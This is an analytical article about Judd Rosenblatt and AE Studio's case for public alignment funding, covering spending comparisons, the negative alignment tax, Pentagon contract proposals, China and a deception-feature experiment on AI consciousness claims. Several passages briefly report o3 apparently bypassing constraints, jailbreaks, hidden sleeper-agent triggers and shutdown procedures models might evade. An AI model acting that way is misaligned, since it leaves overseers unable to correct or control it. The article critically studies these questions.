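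So training can fix the faults developers find and leave others in place. It is harder to say whether the model "underneath" is misaligned, because researchers have no accepted way to measure a model's alignment apart from its behavior. AE also overstates how easily the protections fail. It writes that a jailbroken model will do everything it was trained to refuse, while Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4 as susceptible "with effort."

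### How little is spent

Rosenblatt told City Journal that "very little has been invested" in alignment, but he didn't give a figure. AI companies don't generally report alignment spending separately, so any comparison has to use figures that measure different things. The spending figures for the largest technology companies come from Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

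| Spending | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, plans for 2026 | Up to about $740 billion | All capital spending, including data centers for ordinary cloud computing |
| Stargate, a data-center plan announced in January 2025 | $500 billion | Construction and equipment over several years |
| OpenAI Foundation, pledge for the year from spring 2026 | At least $1 billion | Disease research, jobs, community programs and "AI resilience," which includes model safety |
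| AE's core alignment team | $4.5 million to $6 million a year | Estimated salaries only |

Model safety is only one item within one of the OpenAI Foundation's programs, but even if the foundation spent its whole $1 billion on alignment, that would be about 0.14% of what the four companies plan to spend. The table leaves out safety teams inside AI companies, government institutes and other charities, whose spending could easily raise the total several times over. Even $10 billion a year would be about 1.4% of the companies' planned spending.

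The gap is therefore real, but smaller than these figures suggest, because data centers cost far more than researchers and alignment researchers use them too. It would be fairer to compare spending on alignment research with spending on research to make models more capable, but the companies don't publish that split.

Rosenblatt also compares America with China, but his evidence for the comparison is poor. In the 2025 article he wrote that Beijing had set up an $8.2 billion fund "dedicated to centralized AI control research." China launched a fund of that size in January 2025, but it is the National AI Industry Investment Fund, whose name suggests general investment in the AI industry. Treating all of it as alignment money makes China look far ahead on the kind of spending he wants America to increase.

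### The negative alignment tax

People in the field have usually assumed that making AI safe carries a penalty, called an alignment tax. In September 2024, AE argued in *The case for a negative alignment tax* that this tax can be negative, because some alignment methods make a model more capable. If so, companies would adopt those methods out of self-interest, and competition would push the industry toward safety. The post describes the best case as a method that eliminates the risk of extinction and that every developer would need to use to stay competitive.

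The main example in Rosenblatt's case for funding alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the Journal, he wrote that using AI before RLHF was like "hiring a genius who ignores requests." OpenAI then used the method to turn an existing model into ChatGPT. Rosenblatt says this increased the value of AI by trillions of dollars. He told City Journal that Anthropic's research had confirmed the benefit in models above 10 billion parameters. Other results are mixed. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model that used RLHF, the model's scores fell on some translation and question-answering tests, and OpenAI recovered most but not all of the loss.

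RLHF is an especially awkward example for AE, because the company says RLHF doesn't align the underlying model. If that is right, the trillions came from making models useful and polite, and are little evidence of what deeper alignment would earn. In its 2024 post, AE conceded that RLHF "probably won't scale" and called the whole idea "fairly speculative and optimistic." Rosenblatt did not include those reservations in his Journal piece.

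Commenters on the post also pointed out a problem with AE's comparison of GPT-4 with its raw version before RLHF. AE had found the finished model both safer and more useful, but RLHF had taught it to answer questions as well as to refuse dangerous ones. Measuring the alignment tax would require comparing the finished model with one given the same helpfulness training but no harmlessness training. One commenter doubted that dropping the harmlessness training would hurt capability. AE accepted that it may be "too simplistic" to say that a whole technique has a negative tax, but maintained that undiscovered methods might improve safety and capability together.

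According to *The case for a negative alignment tax*, about 65% of the alignment researchers AE surveyed disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are "mutually exclusive." A reader pointed out that the survey statement was extreme. Someone can reject it and still expect alignment to involve some tradeoff.

Another commenter argued that an agent with one goal must become worse at pursuing it if it also has to serve someone else's. Rosenblatt himself replied, proposing that AI be built so that other people's goals are part of its own. He suspected that such a system might be more capable because many social skills depend on understanding others. Self-other overlap, AE's closest attempt at this, slightly reduced general performance in the two larger models.

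The post's other leading example is process supervision, which rewards a model for each good step in its reasoning instead of only for the final answer. AE credited it for large safety gains in OpenAI's o1, but a commenter noted that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied using it. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Rosenblatt told City Journal that the model "strongly reinforces" the case, because reinforcement learning had produced visible reasoning and better results, especially in math.

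Visible reasoning can help people check what a model is doing. But four months later, Rosenblatt repeated Palisade's hypothesis that reinforcement learning on math and coding problems may have taught o3 to bypass constraints. If so, the kind of training he had praised as good for alignment may also cause the behavior he was warning about. Better reasoning made these models more capable, but whether it also improved their alignment is much less clear.

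The argument has since moved closer to AE's own research. AE Studio lists a July 2026 Wall Street Journal article, "How to Beat China and Make AI Safe," and summarizes its claim that alignment "improves capability while cordoning off dangerous knowledge." The listing doesn't name an author, so it doesn't establish that Rosenblatt wrote the article, although the argument is certainly his. The part about dangerous knowledge resembles GRAM. But in its first experiment GRAM did slightly worse than an ordinary model on the topics it kept, so it is better evidence that alignment slightly reduces capability than that it improves it.

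AE Studio's *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* compares alignment with the F-16, a fighter whose designers insisted on a light airframe when military leaders thought the idea naïve. The comparison shows that a constraint can turn out to be an advantage, but it can't show that alignment will be one.

### Why companies don't pay for it themselves

Rosenblatt told City Journal that he would rather see private industry invest more in alignment, "which is better for them anyway." If alignment made AI more profitable, companies should already be funding it without encouragement. He says they hold back because research is "a risky unknown process." Nobody knows in advance which directions will work, but the ones that do can be worth orders of magnitude more than safer projects.

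Risk alone doesn't explain much, since AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers without knowing whether they will earn the money back. A commenter on AE's post suggested a simpler reason. Companies may get more capability for their money elsewhere, so they could pass over alignment even if it were profitable. AE replied that some alignment methods might be the cheapest way to gain certain capabilities, but it couldn't name one that companies were neglecting.

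In the Journal, Rosenblatt wrote that whoever finds the next breakthrough will "corner the alignment market" and "dominate the entire AI economy." Returns that large would give investors a reason to pay for the research. His claim conflicts with another argument he could make for public funding, which economists often apply to basic research, that a company which pays for a discovery can't keep it to itself. RLHF, for example, spread to all the leading developers, so whoever invented it captured only part of the benefit.

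Companies also have the most reason to fund alignment research whose results customers notice. RLHF was profitable because people prefer a chatbot that answers their questions. A method that prevented a rare catastrophe and changed nothing else would be hard to sell, even if it were worth far more to everyone. The public would suffer most of the harm from such a catastrophe, so governments have a reason to fund that research even if it never makes a model more capable.

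## What he asks governments to do

Rosenblatt wants the federal government to pay for alignment research that companies neglect, and to attach alignment conditions to the contracts and land it offers them. He does not want broad rules for every AI developer. He makes this case mainly to conservatives, arguing largely that it would help America stay ahead of China.

### A Manhattan Project for alignment

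He proposed a "Manhattan Project" for alignment in an opinion article for InsideSources, which supplies commentary to newspapers. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's undated copy, *How Trump can make AI safe*, came out after January 20, 2025, because it calls Joe Biden a former president. It also mentions "the next president" and Biden's November 2024 meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping, so Rosenblatt probably wrote the article around the time of Donald Trump's inauguration.

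Jacob Helberg, Trump's choice for a senior State Department post, had called for a Manhattan Project-style program to win the AI race. Rosenblatt agreed, but wanted the project to prioritize alignment as well as capabilities. Under his proposal, the government would greatly increase funding for neglected approaches and pursue many unconventional ideas at once, alongside private companies. He did not propose a budget or say which agency should run it. In his February 2025 interview with City Journal, he suggested that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could eventually spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

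The Manhattan Project comparison conveys the scale he has in mind, but the original project had a single goal, and a test explosion showed it had succeeded. Alignment researchers have no equivalent test. Officials could spend billions on many unlikely ideas without knowing whether any had worked.

Rosenblatt also wrote that OpenAI employees projected that AI could replace most intellectual labor within 18 months. AI had not done so by around mid-2026, when that period ended. In December 2025 he cited company leaders who expected AI to match human experts in every cognitive field within 12 to 18 months, or by mid-2027 at the latest. These forecasts make his case sound urgent, but officials may discount the newer one if they remember that the earlier one did not come true.

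### Three steps for national security

The Wall Street Journal (2025) published his most detailed proposals on December 1, 2025. In *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) asked the government to take three steps:

1. Fund neglected alignment research directly, as it has long funded cryptography and semiconductor security.
2. Require alignment research in the Defense Department's major AI contracts. Companies would have to devote computing resources to interpretability, shutdown procedures that a model can't get around, keeping a model's objectives stable over long periods, and eliminating sleeper agents (hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off).
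3. Create special zones for AI research on federal land, with alignment requirements from the start.

The contract requirement is the most practical of these proposals because the Pentagon can set conditions on what it buys without a new law for the whole industry. The Pentagon was negotiating AI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Rosenblatt and Berg didn't say what share should go to alignment, but 5% of a $200 million contract would be $10 million, more than the estimated combined annual salaries of AE's alignment team.

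They gave the land proposal only one sentence. Rosenblatt had explained it better in February, when he suggested that companies with data centers on federal land dedicate a percentage of their computing power to alignment.

None of the three steps appears to have become federal policy as of December 2026. The nearest program is the Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered a week before the Journal article appeared. Under it, the government works with technology companies and universities to turn federal data into scientific discoveries (Beaumont, 2025, *Trump orders ‘Genesis Mission’ for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs*). Rosenblatt and Berg approved of the program as an investment in capability, but said the government had failed to match it with spending on alignment.

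### The case to conservatives

In the InsideSources article, Rosenblatt argued that unaligned AI would threaten American sovereignty as much as Chinese-built AI. He praised Trump's deal-making on the Abraham Accords and said the same skill could produce a framework for responsible AI development. AE Studio also lists a New York Post article, "Trump's war on 'woke AI' is just Step 1," which starts from a complaint familiar to conservatives.

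Rosenblatt's favorite precedent is Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist who wrote *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962). He mentioned Kahn in the InsideSources article, the City Journal interview and the December article. Kahn planned for nuclear catastrophe without calling for disarmament, so he is a useful model for conservatives who think AI could kill everyone but don't want America to stop building it.

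Rosenblatt told City Journal that he was "not a big fan of government involvement with anything generally." He worried that heavy regulation would slow alignment research along with everything else and let a less aligned competitor win. His example was the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, then a bill meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination." He said it would probably be a disaster, because nobody could build an AI system that met its standard. He admitted that he was no expert on disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even unintended ones. The narrower version that Texas enacted in June 2025 prohibits developing AI with the intent to discriminate, and a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent, so his main objection no longer applies.

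He supports strict export controls on AI chips and better security at AI companies. He also wants some oversight of open models, because a developer could hide a sleeper agent in one. His contract and land conditions would apply only to companies that choose to take federal money or use federal land, which is consistent with his dislike of broad regulation.

### Access in Washington and the conflict of interest

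Rosenblatt said in February 2025 that he had recently met "various people in Congress." He said that many members were privately very worried about extinction from AI and wanted to legislate, but that Republicans were waiting to see what the Trump administration would propose. AE now says it works with senior officials on Capitol Hill, in the White House and across defense agencies.

Neither he nor AE has named those officials or said what came of the meetings, and no official appears to have confirmed them publicly. The eMerge Americas biography describes similar work, but speakers often supply such biographies themselves. A chief executive who writes in the Journal could plausibly get such meetings, but there is no good evidence that they changed any policy.

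Rosenblatt urges the government to buy alignment research, and AE advertises its own to government agencies. AE says that three procurement marketplaces have assessed its work as "Awardable." DARPA, IARPA (the intelligence agencies' research arm) and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office each run one, and the product listed on the third is GRAM. "Awardable" status makes it easier for an agency to buy the work, but it isn't a contract, and AE doesn't name any agency that has bought anything.

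If the Pentagon required alignment research in its major contracts, AE would be an obvious subcontractor. In a note, the Journal identified Rosenblatt and Berg as AE executives but did not say whether AE was already seeking government work.

AE doesn't seem to have answered this objection directly, but it has a reasonable defense. It argues that alignment makes AI reliable under pressure and is therefore a national asset, whoever supplies it. AE's 2023 list of neglected approaches already included lobbying for government funding, and AE was then paying for its research out of its own profits. The GRAM listing must have come later, since the team published that work in 2026. Larger companies and universities would also compete for any new money. The advocacy probably didn't begin as a sales pitch, but officials should still get advice on these proposals from people who wouldn't profit from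 them.

Governments would also need a way to tell real alignment research from work that is only labeled that way. In the City Journal interview, McGillis asked how a company could credibly show officials that it was trying to solve alignment. Rosenblatt called it "a great question" that was "probably worth further reflecting on," but did not answer it. Ten months later, he and Berg listed the kinds of research that contracts should require. That narrows the problem, but they didn't say who would check the work or what would count as success.

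Rosenblatt argues that alignment can improve capability. If the same research can serve both purposes, a company can describe ordinary product development as alignment and charge the government for it. Paying for results would help where someone can measure them. For example, an outside laboratory could test whether a model resists shutdown, but testing for "long-term objective stability" would be much harder.

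### What he says about China

In early 2025 Rosenblatt suggested that Xi Jinping might be an "AI doomer," someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. He told City Journal that China's only Turing Award winner, whose views Xi reportedly relied on, was extremely worried about extinction. He had also heard that Henry Kissinger, shortly before he died, tried to persuade Xi of the danger. Rosenblatt hoped Trump could use that fear to make China slow down or follow America's lead. But he cautioned that AI risk might be only Xi's 20th or 100th priority.

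Later evidence supports the idea that China's leadership takes loss of control seriously. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warns that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). An essay in a party journal doesn't reveal Xi's own priorities, though, and it is not an offer to slow down.

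By December 2025 Rosenblatt was describing China differently, writing with Berg that Beijing was "moving systematically" on alignment and that it understood that alignment research speeds up capabilities. They now used the $8.2 billion fund's proper name but still cited it as evidence that China was ahead on alignment. They also quoted China's policy of building "safe, reliable and controllable" AI. That policy shows that Beijing wants control, but it doesn't show that Beijing expects control to make AI more capable.

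He also claimed that China would probably stay behind if America kept strict export controls and continued to invest in computing power. China is still behind, but the gap is small. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at 2–3 months in 2026, down from 12–14 months, even though America tightened chip controls over the same period. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts China's best downloadable model about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts America's lead at about seven months and identifies computing power as China's main bottleneck.

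The estimates differ partly because they compare different models and tasks. They also tend to leave out systems that American companies haven't released, so the true lead may be longer. But Rosenblatt wants America to solve alignment first and keep its technological lead, and even seven months is little time for a problem that nobody knows how to solve. If the lead is that short, an agreement with China would be worth more than he suggested in 2025.

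### AI consciousness and the Ohio bill

Rosenblatt's interest in AI consciousness predates his campaign in Washington. In 2024 he hosted a panel, "The Path to Conscious AI", at the South by Southwest festival with the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Michael Graziano and with Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute. In a post about the panel, AE Studio argued that treating conscious AI as unconscious would be worse than the opposite mistake. AE also suspected that consciousness helps make people cooperative, so understanding it might help with alignment. Seth has since won a prize for an essay arguing that consciousness belongs to living systems, not computation, according to Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution*.

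*If AI Becomes Conscious, We Need to Know* (Berg and Rosenblatt, 2026) made this argument in the Journal around the turn of 2026. It objected to Ohio House Bill 469, in which Representative Thaddeus Claggett proposes to declare all AI systems "nonsentient entities." It asked governments to support "systematic investigation" and leave the question open, but did not ask for AI rights.

The bill would declare AI systems nonsentient for all legal purposes and deny them any form of legal personhood, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. It would also stop them from marrying or holding decision-making roles in companies. Claggett's main concern is responsibility. He told Route Fifty that courts must hold the human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind" (*What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025).

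Berg and Rosenblatt acknowledged that liability is a real issue, but they exaggerated when they said the Ohio bill would declare AI nonsentient "forever." A later legislature could amend the law, and a legal definition doesn't stop scientists from studying whether AI is sentient. Their objection still has some merit, because Ohio could make people liable for what their AI systems do without declaring anything about consciousness.

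The Ohio Senate's *House Bill 469 Committee Activity* lists three hearings on the bill in the House Technology and Innovation Committee between October 21 and November 13, 2025. A representative of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risk, disagreed with Rosenblatt and testified in favor. A representative of TechNet, a technology industry group, testified against. In August 2026 the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* page still showed no activity on the bill after the third hearing. The bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the session ends on December 31, 2026.

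### The Llama experiment

The article's main evidence came from AE's own research. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) tested seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models by telling them to focus on their own focusing, then asking what the direct subjective experience was, if any. The models described an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. After other prompts, six of the seven almost never described one. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, claimed experience every time when the researchers asked the question with no preparation.

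The researchers then tested whether such claims were an act, using a sparse autoencoder on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. This tool separates a model's internal activity into features that researchers can label and adjust. In each trial, they picked two to four features associated with deception or roleplay, turned them all down or all up, and asked the model whether it was conscious. They ran 50 trials in each direction.

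| Preparation before the question | Claimed consciousness, deception features turned down | Claimed consciousness, deception features turned up |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on its own focusing | 96% | 16% |
| Write about Roman history, generate ideas about consciousness, or no preparation | 0% | 0% |

Turning up the model's roleplay features produced far fewer claims of consciousness, when it should have produced more if the model had been playing a conscious character. The model also scored 0.44 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with these features turned down, compared with 0.20 with them turned up. This is decent evidence that the claims weren't deliberate roleplay. In The Cognitive Revolution's *More Truthful AIs Report Conscious Experience*, host Nathan Labenz noted that the writer Scott Alexander, who dismisses most arguments about AI consciousness, accepts this general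 kind of lie detection as real evidence.

The Journal article reported the 96% but not the zeros from the other prompts. If Llama believed it was conscious and lied whenever it denied this, turning down deception should have produced some admissions after those prompts too. Berg and colleagues take the zeros as a sign that the effect depends on the model attending to itself, which fits theories that link consciousness to self-reference. The zeros also fit a simpler explanation, that the unusual prompt leads the model to imitate human writing about meditation and introspection.

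Berg and colleagues acknowledge that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing the imitation as roleplay, in which case the deception features wouldn't detect it. They also say their findings are not direct evidence of consciousness. The Journal article repeats that caveat but then says the result shows that the claims are "not random outputs the model learned to parrot," although the experiment can't rule out learned imitation. The feature labels are also uncertain, since similar features are hard to tell apart and one labeled "deception" may affect other behavior.

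Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether models were lying. They trained classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it took a statement to be true, even when they had ordered it to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth. They then asked Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models about their own sentience. The models said that humans were sentient but that they themselves were not, and Kaiser and Enderby's classifiers showed no clear sign that they were lying. This is compatible with AE's result, because Kaiser and Enderby didn't use AE's prompt about focus, and Llama also denied being conscious in AE's experiment when it didn't get that prompt.

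Berg and Rosenblatt have better support for their claim that companies train models to deny consciousness. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) examines such denials in 115 models and argues that training a model to misdescribe itself also makes it less trustworthy about its intentions. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces the standard denial through the training of two families of small models. The denial was almost absent from the text the models first learned from, but common in the example conversations that developers later used to turn them into assistants.

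Šekrst concludes that trained denials of consciousness are worthless as evidence, and so are claims of it. For either to count, the statement would have to be about the model itself and depend on the state it describes. No system in the study met both conditions. The systems were far smaller than Llama 70B, so the finding may not apply to it, but the standard is sensible and AE's experiment doesn't meet it.

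The article also cited Anthropic's finding that its models can sometimes detect changes in their own internal states. That finding may not apply to the model AE tested. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the result on a larger Llama model, and its author suspects the ability comes from Anthropic's particular training.

Berg and Rosenblatt argue on strategic grounds that if we deny that conscious systems are conscious, those systems might learn that they can't trust us and become "rational adversaries." They described the consequences of the opposite mistake, treating systems as conscious when they aren't, as wasted resources and confused users. In their research paper, they had also warned that this mistake could draw attention away from more tractable safety problems, which is a serious drawback for people who think alignment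 is badly underfunded. An AI system could also learn from its training to treat people as adversaries without being conscious.
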